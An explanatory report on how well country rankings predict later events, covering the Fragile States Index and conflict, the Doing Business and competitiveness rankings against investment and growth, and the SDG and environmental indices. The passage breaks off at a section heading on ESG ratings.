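Analysts draw on three sources for the scores. Software searches 45 to 50 million articles and reports a year for phrases linked to each indicator. Bodies such as the World Bank supply statistics, and a team of researchers reviews the year's main events in every country. The Fund for Peace keeps its software and search terms private, according to its page *Does the public have access to the data in this index*, so outsiders can download the scores but cannot reproduce them.

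The Fund for Peace says that the index makes "early warning of conflict" accessible to policy-makers, but also says, in *What do the colors and categories in the index*, that the ratings "do not necessarily forecast" when violence or collapse may come. It adds that a country in a middling category may be deteriorating faster than one in a worse category, and so could see violence sooner. *Estimating State Instability* (2012), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, classes the index with measures of current conditions and treats predictive models separately. Almost any outcome would be compatible with the Fund for Peace's statements, so testing the index against past events requires a more specific claim, such as that most of the next year's new conflicts will begin in the 20 countries with the highest scores.

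### Why a good list contains mostly calm countries

Suppose 160 countries are at peace at the start of a year, and a new conflict begins in four of them during the year. A list of the 20 most fragile countries includes three of the four.

| | New conflict | No new conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Not on the list | 1 | 139 | 140 |
| Total | 4 | 156 | 160 |

The list of 20 countries includes three of the four that have conflicts (75 per cent), but the other 17 countries on it (85 per cent) have none. The main reason is the low base rate, meaning the share of all countries where conflict occurs, which is 4 out of 160, or 2.5 per cent. Even a perfect ranking would have 16 countries without conflict in its top 20.

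The share of warnings that prove right, called precision, depends on the base rate b, the share of conflicts found (s) and the share of calm countries listed by mistake (f):

precision = s × b / [s × b + f × (1 − b)]

The ranking flags three of the four countries where conflict broke out (s = 0.75) and 17 of the 156 where it did not (f = 0.109), so its precision is 3/20, or 0.15. If conflict broke out in 40 of the 160 countries, the same s and f would give a precision of about 0.70.

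Despite its false alarms, the list is informative. A country on the list has a 15 per cent chance of conflict, about 21 times the chance of a country off it. A random choice of 20 countries would include only 0.5 countries with a conflict on average. Overall accuracy does not reflect the list's usefulness, because the list classifies 89 per cent of countries correctly, while a forecast of peace everywhere would be right for 97.5 per cent without identifying any conflicts.

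Longer lists include more of the countries where conflicts begin, but also more that stay calm. The 2024 Fragile States Index places 29 countries in its "Alert" category, with scores of at least 90 points, and another 79 in "Warning". If four new conflicts began in a year, at least 96 per cent of these 108 countries would see none. The OECD's *States of Fragility 2025* (2025) lists 61 places with high or extreme fragility.

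Whether 17 false alarms are too many depends on the response to a warning. If a team of mediators halves the risk of conflict wherever it goes, sending one to each of the 20 countries would prevent 1.5 conflicts on average, or one for about every 13 teams. Thirteen teams cost little compared with a war, but the same rate would be hard to justify for sending troops. A calm year also does not prove a warning wrong. A country whose risk stays at 15 per cent a year has about a 56 per cent chance of a new conflict within five years. With four conflicts a year, one more or less on the list changes the share of conflicts predicted by 25 percentage points, so a test needs many years of outcomes.

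### The Arab Spring

*Predicting Revolt* (Buterbaugh, Calin and Marchant-Shapiro, 2017) tested whether measures of state fragility predicted violent protest and adverse regime changes in the uprisings that spread from Tunisia across the Arab world in 2011. None of the measures did, in any of several analyses. A simpler model, which the researchers built from earlier studies of protest and revolt, predicted each country's level of involvement better than any of the indices.

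The indices' failure is stronger evidence than the model's success, because the publishers scored countries before the uprisings, while Buterbaugh and colleagues chose their model's variables afterwards. Drawing on earlier research limits the benefit of hindsight, but it still left them many variables to choose from. The sample is also small. By Dawes's rule of 15 to 20 cases per predictor, the Arab League's 22 members are enough to estimate only one weight. The model suggests that simple information might have been more useful than the indices, but showing that the model forecasts better would require testing it, unchanged, on later uprisings.

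Chenoweth and Ulfelder (2015) came closer to such a test. They compared several theories of why major nonviolent uprisings begin, combined the best-performing variables from each, and forecast the uprisings of 2011 and 2012, which they had left out of the data used to build the models. The results were mixed, and they suggest that researchers should pay more attention to people's choices and less to structural conditions. A model built afterward to fit the Arab Spring would probably do worse on the next wave of protest.

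The Fund for Peace says its index is mainly meant to measure trends within each country. Yet Syria and Egypt were both ranked as less fragile, relative to other countries, in the years before their 2011 uprisings. Werrell, Femia and Sternberg (2015) report in *Did We See It Coming* that between 2006 and 2010 Syria moved from 33rd most fragile to 48th, and Egypt from 31st to 49th. Both would have been on a list of the 50 most fragile countries in 2010, but not on a list of 20. A country's rank can improve merely because others get worse, but these moves are large.

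Werrell and colleagues think that the index paid too little attention to food and water. Syria had a severe drought from 2007, and the world price of wheat, which Egypt imports in large quantities, more than doubled between June 2010 and February 2011. This explanation is plausible, but they chose it knowing which countries had uprisings. They also found that an index of vulnerability to climate change, which does include food and water, showed Syria and Egypt improving over the same years.

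Venger and Miethe (2017) found more support for the Fragile States Index as a predictor of when mass protest begins. In *Volatile Places, Volatile Times*, they used the index and the World Bank's governance indicators to study 26 countries with mass protest movements over two decades. The year before mass protest began was often one of the most fragile in the country's record up to then. But the measures were poor at showing which countries were at greater risk, and countries that had revolutions did not necessarily have the worst scores.

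The timing result is encouraging but hard to use for warnings. If a country has five annual scores before the protests, there is a 40 per cent probability that the last is among the two worst by chance alone, and a higher probability if scores are generally rising. All 26 countries had protest movements, so the study also cannot show how often a similar peak occurs and no protest movement follows.

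Agreement between indices doesn't show that they predict conflict. Hughes, Moyer and Sisk (2011) compared six measures in *Vulnerability to Intrastate Conflict*, a report for the United States Institute of Peace. Four of them, from the Fund for Peace, the Brookings Institution, Carleton University and George Mason University, had similar frameworks and usually rated countries similarly. The other two, from the University of Maryland and the Economist Intelligence Unit, differed more from those four and from each other. Hughes and colleagues could not call any measure clearly superior, because nobody had systematically compared them with actual outbreaks of violence. Many of the measures had not rated Libya as particularly vulnerable.

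### Continuing conflicts and first onsets

Hughes and colleagues note that Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Somalia routinely topped fragility lists. All three had been in conflict for decades. War directly raises a country's score on the Fragile States Index, because people flee, public services collapse and foreign forces intervene. Since wars tend to last, this makes the score correlate with the next year's conflict even if the index contains no information about where wars begin.

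Ukraine ranks 22nd in the 2024 edition, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion. That rank fairly describes the country's condition, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone could have used the index to anticipate the war.

Suppose that 160 countries are at peace and 20 are at war. A year later, 15 of those 20 are still at war, and four of the 160 have entered new conflicts. An analyst who predicts no change will name the 20 countries already at war. That prediction identifies 15 of the year's 19 conflicts, or 79 per cent, and 75 per cent of its warnings are right, but it misses all four new conflicts. Any index that claims to predict conflict should do better than this baseline, and its publisher should report results for new conflicts separately.

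First onsets are harder to predict because a country at peace shows only indirect signs of risk, such as repression or a young population, while a continuing war leaves plain evidence in deaths and refugees. The indirect signs change slowly, so they are more useful for predicting where conflict is likely than when it will begin. Small events can also set off large ones. A street vendor's self-immolation triggered the uprising in Tunisia, as the World Bank economist Elena Ianchovichina recalls in Democracy Digest, and until then most observers had thought Arab states more stable than other developing countries.

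Some statistical models focus on the onset of instability. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) studied the years from 1955 to 2003. Their model used only a few variables to distinguish, two years ahead, countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable, with over 80 per cent accuracy. Because onsets are rare, most warnings from a model with about this accuracy would still be false. If it classified exactly 80 per cent of each group correctly in the invented year, it would find 3.2 of the four conflicts on average but also give 31 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its warnings would be right.

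*The Future is a Moving Target* re-examined the same model and found that its predictive power varied substantially over time, peaking between 1995 and 2004, the period Goldstone and colleagues had used to test it. They had followed sound practice by testing on separate data, but the model's success in that period did not guarantee that it would predict as well later.

### Fragility as a probability

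Margalef (2026), in *A Probabilistic Measure of State Fragility*, replaces the index score with an estimated chance that a state will fail in the following year. Margalef argues that calling a country fragile because it is at war is like calling a glass fragile after it has broken. A state counts as failed if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Conflict: deaths pass set limits, for example more than 250 in a year and more than 2 per 100,000 people in one of two databases, or pass lower limits and more than double in a year.
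- Loss of territory: the state governs less than 75 per cent of its land.
- Administrative failure: the rule of law is very weak and corruption in government very high, and in the same year an index of basic services, such as electricity, vaccination and schooling, falls by at least 2 per cent.

The estimates come from a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built on a random part of the data. The predictors include civil liberties, population structure, inflation and whether the state is already failing. The model is retrained for each year's forecast, using only data from earlier years. The results cover 160 countries from 2005 to 2021.

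About 75 per cent of failed states are still failing a year later, and more than half are still failing after ten years. Because failure tends to persist, Margalef reports performance for all cases and for onsets alone. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than chance, and the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average share of warnings that are correct as the list of warnings grows to include every failure.

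| Outcome | ROC area, all cases | ROC area, onsets | Precision–recall area, all cases | Precision–recall area, onsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State failure | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Conflict | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| Loss of territory | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Weak institutions | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Worsening public services | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The first row uses the figures in the paper's text, and the paper's chart shows each of those four figures 0.01 lower. For onsets, the precision–recall area of 0.17 means that most warnings of a first failure are false, even though the ROC area is 0.84. Similarly, the invented list of 20 has a single cut-off that implies an ROC area of about 0.82, but only 15 per cent of its warnings are right. A precision–recall area of 0.17 is still much better than chance, because random warnings would score about 0.025 if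 onsets happened in 2.5 per cent of countries.

The row for weak institutions shows how much persistence can inflate a forecast's score. The model is almost perfect at identifying countries whose institutions will be weak next year, because they are usually weak already. When only new cases count, the area under the precision–recall curve falls from 0.97 to 0.07. The score for worsening public services shows no such drop because services rarely worsen badly for several years in a row, so almost every case is new.

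When Margalef removed the variables that define failure, the most useful predictors became political conditions such as civil liberties and the exclusion of social groups from power. Economic growth and inflation added little. Margalef stresses that these links are not causal, so a government cannot use them to work out how to lower its risk.

This is a more informative test than most indices have had, but it leaves three gaps. Margalef did not test the Fragile States Index or a simple forecast of no change on the same outcomes, so the size of the improvement over either is unknown. The paper checks how well the probabilities separate states that fail from those that do not, but not whether they are calibrated. The model learns only from earlier years, but Margalef chose its variables and thresholds in 2026, knowing what had happened. Hindsight may also have influenced several of the variables,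 which are experts' judgements about a country's politics. Forecasts published now for later years would avoid both effects of hindsight.

### Warnings that prevent what they foretell

A correct warning can look wrong if someone acts on it and prevents the crisis. J. J. Messner of the Fund for Peace told The Cipher Brief in *Indicators of Political Instability* (2016) that some countries had formed parliamentary committees to study their Fragile States Index results and find ways to improve.

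Suppose that in the invented year five of the 20 listed countries were heading for conflict and mediators prevented two of the wars. The record would show three correct warnings and 17 false alarms, as in the table, but two of the apparent false alarms would have been right, so the list's true precision would be 25 per cent, not 15. A tester who ignored the mediators would underrate the index, and by a larger margin if they had prevented more of the wars.

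A country near the top of a fragility list may stay calm because the warning led someone to prevent a conflict, which is a good reason to be cautious about counting false alarms. But prevention can be used to excuse almost any false alarm unless there is evidence that someone acted and that the action worked. It also can't explain missed conflicts, such as the war in Libya, a country that many of the measures had not rated as especially vulnerable. Warnings may sometimes make conflict more likely, for example by frightening away investors whom a weak economy needs.

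If donors give extra help to every country in the "Alert" category, researchers could estimate the effect of that help by comparing countries at or just above 90 points with those just below, whose risks are nearly the same. Fewer conflicts in the first group would be evidence that the warnings had prevented some. Comparing all countries with similar scores by whether they received help after a warning would mislead, because donors may choose the places in most danger. Only a few countries are near the cutoff in any year and new conflicts are rare, so a comparison there would need decades of scores and records of how donors responded.

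## Business-climate and competitiveness rankings, growth and gaming

A government can quickly shorten the official procedure for registering a company by amending a law. Rankings of business conditions reward such changes, and many ministers expect investment and growth to follow. Tests have found little evidence that better overall rankings lead to either, although some of the individual reforms do seem to help.

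### What the two rankings measure

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked economies by how easy their rules made it to run a small or medium-sized company. It grew from five indicators covering 133 countries in the 2004 edition to twelve covering 190 in the 2020 edition, according to *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* (2022), by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group. Ten of the twelve indicators counted towards the ranking, including starting a business, getting credit, paying taxes and enforcing contracts.

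According to Whelan and Adhikari (2021), in *Do Business-Friendly Reforms Boost GDP?*, the Bank asked lawyers, accountants and other professionals how long certain tasks would take, and what they would cost, for a typical company in each country's largest business city. About 60 per cent of the data came from reading the law. The Bank then scored each indicator from 0 to 100, where 100 was the best practice, and called the result the "distance to frontier", although a high score meant a short distance. In the 2017 edition, for example, the frontier for getting an electricity connection was 18 days and the worst case was 248 days, so a country where it took 133 days would score (248 − 133) / (248 − 18) = 50 per cent for time.

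The World Economic Forum publishes the Global Competitiveness Index. Kordalska and Olczyk (2016), in *Global Competitiveness and Economic Growth*, describe an index of 112 components in 12 groups, or "pillars", such as institutions, infrastructure and innovation. It combines statistics and a yearly survey of business executives into a score from 1 to 7, with weights that depend on each country's stage of development.

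The Forum wrote that a more competitive economy "likely grows faster over time". In the Doing Business reports from 2010 to 2020, the Bank's evaluators counted 89 claims that better scores, or the conditions behind them, lead to better development outcomes, most often more jobs and economic growth.

### Doing Business and investment

The Bank was more guarded about foreign investment, but it did publish a test of whether its scores were related to it. Anderson and Gonzalez (2012), in the Bank's case study *Does Doing Business matter for foreign direct investment?*, began with a simple comparison of the investment economies received in 2011. The ten economies with the best scores received an average of $50.4 billion each, the middle ten $14.4 billion and the lowest ten $1.3 billion.

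Large, rich economies would attract more investment whatever their rules, so Anderson and Gonzalez also ran regressions on 145 to 160 economies. They compared each economy's score with foreign investment the following year, controlling for income, population, inflation, governance, openness to trade and raw-material exports. Higher scores were still associated with more investment, and for an economy with an average score, one extra point was associated with $250–500 million more a year. The results were similar when they compared 2005 scores with average investment over the next five years.

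This was a stricter test than many indices have had, because it measured the outcome after the score and included income as a baseline, but it did not include earlier investment as one. Nobody could have used the 2005 scores as a forecast at the time, because the Bank only began to publish the combined distance-to-frontier score in 2010. The effect is also hard to interpret as a single dollar figure, because an extra $300 million was 21 per cent of Costa Rica's yearly inflow but only about 2 per cent of the average for the middle ten economies.

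Anderson and Gonzalez warned that their correlations did not prove causation. They modelled their analysis on an earlier study by Jayasuriya, which found a link between rankings and foreign investment overall but not among developing countries alone. Jayasuriya, in *The World Bank Doing Business Rankings*, suggests that foreign firms may ignore how developing countries rank because the official time and cost of following the rules often differ from what firms experience.

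A newer test is less favourable to the index. Raballand (2026), in *B-Ready for Another Disappointment*, compared Doing Business scores with both foreign direct investment and gross fixed capital formation, a measure of spending on buildings, machinery and other lasting assets. The data cover 2010–2014 and 2016–2019. Raballand used three methods:

- a pooled regression, which compares all countries and years together
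- a regression with two-way fixed effects, which compares each country with itself over time and removes changes common to all countries in a given year
- local projections, which estimate separately how investment responds one year, two years and more after a change in the score

None of them showed a robust link between improvements in a country's score and either kind of investment. Countries with higher scores had more capital formation, but this link disappeared once Raballand controlled for the fragility of their institutions, so the score seems to have been a proxy for stability. Within countries, the best predictor of domestic investment was how freely money could cross the border, which Doing Business did not measure.

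Raballand also built a rival index from institutional stability, openness to capital flows and openness to trade, and it consistently outperformed Doing Business in comparisons between countries. This suggests what the Bank's index lacked, but Raballand built the rival after the investment had happened, so a fairer test would use investment after 2026. The failure to find an effect within countries doesn't rule out a modest benefit, because investment fluctuates a great deal from year to year and could hide one.

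### Doing Business and growth

Whelan and Adhikari studied national income per person in 165 countries from 2006 to 2017. The Bank had changed its method several times, so they recalculated the scores for all years with a single formula. *Did raising doing business scores boost GDP?* (Adhikari and Whelan, 2023), the final version, has the same main finding, but the figures here come from the 2021 version.

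The data support the Bank only in analyses that leave out earlier GDP and scores. Richer countries had higher scores, and countries whose scores rose more between 2006 and 2017 also grew somewhat faster. In a regression with country and year effects, a 1 per cent higher score was associated with 0.27 per cent more GDP per person. When the regression also included the previous year's GDP and score, the combined effect of the score fell to −0.04 per cent. With data from two earlier years included, the effect was −0.01 per cent and not significant.

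One reason for the change may be reverse causation, in which the outcome affects the score. As a country grows richer, its government may find it easier to simplify regulation. To separate the two directions, Whelan and Adhikari used a vector autoregression, here a pair of equations. One predicts GDP from the previous two years of GDP and scores, and the other predicts the score from the same figures. They then examined what happened after a score rose by more than the second equation predicted. If GDP also rose unexpectedly in the same year, they assumed that GDP had affected the score and not the reverse.

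After an unexpected rise of about 3 per cent in the score, GDP per person fell by up to 0.37 per cent, with the low point four years later. The coefficients also give the effect of a permanent rise:

long-run effect = (sum of the score's coefficients) / (1 − sum of GDP's coefficients) = (−0.095 + 0.069) / (1 − 1.085 + 0.226) = −0.18

A score that stayed 3 per cent higher would therefore lower GDP per person by about 0.55 per cent. However, scores rose after GDP rose.

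The negative effect persisted with other measures of GDP, with ranks in place of scores and with several other estimation methods. Even so, the results are only weak evidence that business-friendly reforms do harm. They are stronger evidence against a large benefit within a few years, at least outside the richest countries. The study's uncertainty bands run only from the 10th to the 90th percentile, a less strict standard than the usual 95 per cent interval. When Whelan and Adhikari instead attributed the same-year association between scores and GDP to the score, the effect was positive in the first year and not significant afterwards. Among the richest quarter of countries, better scores were followed by clearly higher GDP.

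Whelan and Adhikari offer three possible explanations: governments may have made superficial changes to improve their rank, reforms may disrupt business before they help it, or the index may measure business conditions poorly. They also considered whether governments that cut red tape were cutting public spending at the same time, but found no significant drop in spending.

### Which reforms have support

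The components of Doing Business predicted outcomes better than the total score did. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group reviewed the research twice. The first review covered 426 articles from leading journals and found four links that more than one article confirmed. The second began with 9,221 studies and kept the 103 that met strict standards for showing cause and effect. The table combines the main findings from both reviews.

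| Area | What the research supports |
|---|---|
| Starting a business | Higher costs or more steps go with fewer new firms, or with lower growth or profits (confirmed by several articles) |
| Getting credit | Stronger legal rights go with more lending or lower interest rates (confirmed by several articles) |
| Paying taxes | Higher tax rates go with fewer new businesses and less investment (confirmed by several articles) |
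| Trading across borders | Easier procedures go with more trade (confirmed by several articles) |
| Registering property | Easier transfers go with more active property markets and better access to credit, but studies are few |
| Enforcing contracts | Better enforcement goes with more investment and productivity, but not specifically through the practices that Doing Business rewarded |
| Resolving insolvency | More efficient procedures can make borrowing cheaper |
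| Construction permits and electricity | No supporting evidence |

Most of these outcomes are closely tied to the rule in question. Cheaper registration should lead fairly directly to more registered firms, but its effect on national income depends on many other factors. A reform can therefore work as intended even if the total score predicts growth poorly. The total score also gave equal weight to areas with good evidence and areas with none.

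Only 13 per cent of the articles that the Doing Business reports cited as evidence met the stricter review's standards. The evaluators also ran their own regressions of growth, employment, trade and foreign investment on changes in the indicators. Many correlations vanished when they added controls, and some had the wrong sign. For instance, better insolvency scores were correlated with lower employment. The results changed so much with small changes in method that the evaluators decided not to rely on them.

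### Whether competitiveness comes before growth

Kordalska and Olczyk tested the direction of the link between Global Competitiveness Index scores and economic growth in 114 countries from 2006 to 2014. They used the scores as the World Economic Forum first published them, so later revisions did not affect the results.

They tested for Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger. The researcher first predicts a country's growth from its past growth, then adds past index scores and checks whether the prediction improves. If it does, economists say the index "Granger-causes" growth. The researcher also swaps the two series to see whether past growth improves predictions of the index.

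The word "cause" is misleading here, because the test shows only whether one series helps to predict another. Weather forecasts, for example, Granger-cause rain. Similarly, an oil boom could raise executives' confidence this year and output next year, and the index would then appear to cause growth that the boom had caused. The test can also miss real causes. If better schools raise growth after 15 years, a test that uses lags of one or two years will not detect the effect.

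Kordalska and Olczyk report that growth helped to predict the index in 66 per cent of countries. They conclude that the index predicts growth in most low-income countries and most rich OECD members, but among middle-income countries only in large economies such as China and India. This second conclusion depends on how many past years the test includes, according to a count of the significant results in their country tables.

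| Direction | Countries with a link, one year back | Countries with a link, two years back | Countries with a link in either test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth predicts the index | 55 of 114 | 49 of 114 | 75 of 114 |
| The index predicts growth | 49 of 114 | 7 of 114 | 50 of 114 |

The count includes every result that the paper marks as significant, apparently at the 10 per cent level or better. Chance would produce about 11 such results among 114 independent tests, so seven are not evidence that the index predicts growth. The 49 links in the one-year test are also doubtful. The test statistics for 29 of the 31 rich OECD countries lie between 3.9 and 5.1, which is surprisingly uniform for countries as different as Chile and Norway, so something common to the group may be producing the result.

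Growth predicts the index more reliably than the index predicts growth. Two things could explain this. Executives probably give more favourable answers when business is good, and the index partly contains the outcome because it has pillars for the macroeconomic environment and market size. But nine years of data is very little for a test of this kind, especially when the period includes a worldwide recession. The equations as printed also include the other series' value from the same year, so if they are printed correctly, some of the links are not forecasts.

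Posta and Necadova (2019), in *What do the competitiveness indicators tell us about economic performance?*, also found a weak average relationship between the index and economic performance in a large sample of countries. They found some significant links when they separated countries by level of development, but warned that in many cases readers who relied on the index would probably form the wrong expectations.

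### Competing for rank

The World Bank ranked countries because it wanted governments to react. Bank staff argued in a 2005 paper that a single rank creates pressure to reform, since "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". Doshi, Kelley and Simmons quote this paper in *The Power of Ranking* (2019) and present evidence that ranking countries had this effect. The Bank had put data online from 2001 without ranking countries. After it published rankings, governments set up bodies to improve their position and regulatory reforms sped up.

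Doshi and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied the information given to professional investors. The ranking changed how the investors judged opportunities in a country. Money could therefore flow to high-ranked countries even if the ranking measured nothing useful, which makes back-tests hard to interpret. Doshi and colleagues note that earlier studies of investment could not separate the effect of good regulation from the effect of a good rank. One way to separate the two effects would be to study countries whose rank changed only because the Bank revised its method.

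Some governments made the rank itself a goal. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, aimed for 50th place. According to Whelan and Adhikari, a unit in Kenya met every two weeks to track progress on a plan to raise the country's rank. Beck (2021), in *The demise of Doing Business*, sees the result as a case of Goodhart's law, often summarised as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

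The invented countries from the toy index illustrate the law. Suppose that Arvia registers companies quickly because its civil service is competent, and that this competence also attracts investors. Registration time is then a good sign of what investors want. Belmora's government speeds up registration only for the kind of company that the ranking describes, and leaves everything else as slow as before. Belmora's score catches up with Arvia's, but investors have no new reason to choose Belmora. If many governments do the same, the score stops predicting investment.

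Several real cases resemble Belmora:

- Rwanda ranked 38th in the 2020 edition, ahead of the Netherlands in 42nd place, as African Business reports. It had risen to fourth in the world for getting credit, yet in a 2019 survey only 12 per cent of its firms had bank finance for investment.
- Russia rose from 182nd to 26th for construction permits between the 2010 and 2020 editions, while some measures of the obstacles facing firms got worse in business surveys.
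- India rose from 133rd to 63rd overall in the same period, but business groups and foreign investors told the Bank's evaluators that they had not felt the benefit.

These cases do not prove that governments were gaming the index, because a sincere reform can also fail if officials do not apply it or if another obstacle matters more. In India, for example, firms also complained about land and labour markets, which the reforms did not address. The index could also miss real progress. In a sample of 38 Bank-supported country strategies, 74 per cent mostly or fully achieved their aims for the business environment, but only 45 per cent also showed better Doing Business indicators. The evaluators add that some agencies created to improve a country's rank later took on wider reforms.

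If gaming weakened the index, changes in the score should have predicted outcomes better before the rankings began than after. The studies of investment and GDP cannot test this because their data start only in 2010 and 2006, respectively.

### Altered data and the end of the ranking

Governments could also try to influence the Bank. CFO, a business publication, reports that in June 2020 someone at the Bank raised concerns about the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. The Bank paused the report that August and later published an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The Associated Press' *World Bank cancels business report after investigation* (2021) reports that investigators found the Bank's leaders had pressed staff to alter data in favour of China and some other governments.

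China was due to rank 85th in the 2018 edition of Doing Business. At the time, the World Bank's senior leaders were seeking China's support for an increase in the Bank's funding. According to a press account quoted in Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, staff first considered adding Hong Kong's data to China's. When that failed, they changed the data on starting a business, legal rights in getting credit, and paying taxes, and China ranked 78th. The investigation concluded that Kristalina Georgieva, then a senior leader of the Bank and later head of the International Monetary Fund, had been directly involved. Georgieva said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role, according to Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship ‘doing business’ report after investigation*. The Bank ended Doing Business on 16 September 2021.

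The altered data probably had little effect on the back-tests. Moving one of 190 economies by seven places changes a rank correlation by less than 0.01, and Refinitiv's rewriting of its ESG scores was far more extensive. The alterations matter more to anyone who uses a single country's rank, because scores in the middle of the table were so close that small edits could move a country a long way. Whelan and Adhikari calculated that losing five points would have moved China down 27 places but top-ranked New Zealand only ten. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Paul Romer, a former chief economist of the Bank, recalls that he had already expressed concern about how easily the rankings could be manipulated.

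Beck points to two conflicts of interest. The Bank advised governments on how to improve their rank while it was ranking them, and those governments also own the Bank. Separating the advisers from the data team could solve only the first problem.

### B-READY

The Bank's replacement, Business Ready or B-READY, first appeared in 2024 with 50 economies. The 2025 edition covered 101, and the Bank planned a fuller one for 2026, according to the World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025). Lee, Matthews and Reid (2025), in *Weak Private Investment Trends in EMDEs*, describe the main changes:

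| | Doing Business | B-READY |
|---|---|---|
| Area covered | Mainly the largest business city | The whole economy |
| Sources | Professionals' answers about standard cases, and the law | Expert questionnaires and surveys of firms |
| Main result | One overall rank | Separate scores for regulation, public services and efficiency in practice |
| Labour rules | Critics said it rewarded weak protection | Too little or too much protection can lower the score |
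| Raw data | Not all public | All public |

The surveys of firms partly address the complaint that Doing Business measured laws instead of practice. Raballand still expects B-READY to disappoint because it relies heavily on formal rules. The separate scores have not ended interest in a single rank. In January 2026, a Philippine official welcomed the country's ranking of 53rd out of 101, according to The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026).

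Lee and colleagues correlated the first B-READY scores, three for each of ten topics, with foreign investment, domestic private investment and bank credit in 38 developing economies. Fourteen of the 90 correlations were significant at the 5 per cent level, about three times as many as chance would produce if the tests were independent. The efficiency of financial services was linked to all three outcomes, but ease of business entry, a central part of Doing Business, wasn't linked to any of them.

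None of the 14 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 90 tests, although that correction is strict when the scores overlap. Lee and colleagues warn about multiple tests, the small sample and the possible influence of national income, for which they did not adjust. Timing is a larger problem, because the investment and credit figures are averages for 2021 to 2023, while the scores came out in 2024. The regulation and public service scores come from expert questionnaires, and the efficiency scores draw on surveys of firms, most of them from 2023. High investment could therefore have led to better services instead of the reverse. Testing B-READY as a forecast would require comparing the 2024 scores, as first published, with investment from 2025 onwards.

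## Sustainability indices, ESG ratings and later conduct

A ranking of business rules can be tested against investment or growth because it measures neither. Sustainability indices for countries are harder to test because they consist largely of outcomes that a researcher might otherwise test them against, such as life expectancy, access to electricity and carbon emissions. Researchers have tested sustainability ratings of companies more often, since governments keep separate records of pollution, fines and lawsuits.

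### The SDG Index

In 2015 the United Nations adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), from ending hunger to protecting the oceans, with a deadline of 2030. The SDG Index scores countries on all of them. *The SDG Index and Dashboards* (Fuller, Iablonovski and colleagues, 2026) describes a country's score as its progress towards the best possible performance, in per cent. The 2026 edition ranks 169 countries, from Finland (87.4) to South Sudan (39.9). Each indicator has a fixed threshold that applies to every country. For example, a country meets the water threshold if it withdraws no more than 25 per cent of its available fresh water.

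In forecasts that accompany the index, Fuller and colleagues write that at current rates of progress the world will achieve none of the 17 goals by 2030, and that China, ranked 49th, is on track to overtake the United States, ranked 45th.

The publisher changes the indicators every year, so checking such forecasts requires care when comparing editions. The 2026 edition includes rankings recalculated back to 2015 with one set of indicators. A fair test of the China forecast would apply the 2026 indicators and thresholds unchanged to later data.

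Lan and Terbeck (2026), in *Forecasting National Sustainability Trajectories with Deep Learning*, tested whether earlier data could predict later scores in 184 countries. They fitted three models to data up to 2017 and compared the forecasts with actual scores from 2018 to 2022. They did the same for the Human Development Index (HDI).

| Forecasting method | Average error, SDG Index (0 to 100) | Average error, HDI (0 to 1) |
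|---|---|---|
| Neural network using 200 development indicators | 1.10 | 0.008 |
| Straight line through each country's past scores | 1.35 | 0.020 |
| Decision trees using the same indicators and recent scores | 2.32 | 0.036 |

A straight line did almost as well as the neural network for the SDG Index, and better than the decision trees. An average error of 1.35 points is enough to affect ranks. Moving China's 2026 score by that much in either direction would put it anywhere from 42nd to 62nd. China and the United States are only 0.6 points apart.

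Lan and Terbeck did not include a forecast of no change for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from scores that barely move. They also used scores downloaded in February 2026, not the scores as first published. The forecasts were less reliable for later years. Ranges meant to contain 80 per cent of the results contained 96 per cent of SDG Index scores in 2018 but only 57 per cent in 2022, partly because the pandemic and several wars fell in the later years.

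The study shows that the index can be forecast fairly well, but not that it predicts anything else. In six countries, including Ukraine and the United States, SDG Index scores were higher than forecast, while HDI scores were lower. Lan and Terbeck suggest that countries can advance on policy goals while health and incomes suffer. They add that the gap may partly reflect how the two indices are built, since some SDG indicators respond quickly to new policies.

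The UN could score its own projections in 2030. The United Nations Statistics Division's *Technical Note for Progress Assessment 2026* (2026) describes a measure of how likely the world is to meet each target, and says that 139 of the 169 targets have enough data or expert analysis for an assessment. Because the projections are about likelihood, a tester could check their calibration as well as how well they rank the targets.

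### The Environmental Performance Index

The *Environmental Performance Index* (2024) ranks 180 countries on 58 indicators of climate change performance, environmental health and ecosystem vitality. An earlier edition, *Environmental Performance Index 2020* (2020), describes the indicators as a gauge of how close countries are to established policy targets, so they describe present conditions rather than forecast future ones.

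Tests of the Environmental Performance Index against later environmental change are hard to find. *Composite environmental indices* (Stevens et al., 2023) reviewed ten environmental indices, but compared their rankings with one another and not with later outcomes. The 2018 Environmental Performance Index ranked countries in nearly the opposite order to their ecological footprint, a measure of how much people demand from nature. With ranks scaled from 0 to 100, the two rankings differed by an average of 45 points. Unrelated rankings would differ by about 33 points on average, and exactly opposite ones by 50.

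Income probably explains much of this. Stevens et al. note that richer countries tend to score higher on the Environmental Performance Index, which includes things like safe drinking water, and that people in those countries also consume more. The index could therefore do well or badly in a test depending on whether the outcome was clean water or total consumption.

A back-test could remove past forest loss from the score, then check how well the score predicts forest loss over the following ten years. Its baselines would be income and each country's own past trend. One part of the index projects each country's greenhouse gas emissions to 2050, and researchers can compare that projected path with actual emissions every few years.

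### Strengths, concerns and pollution

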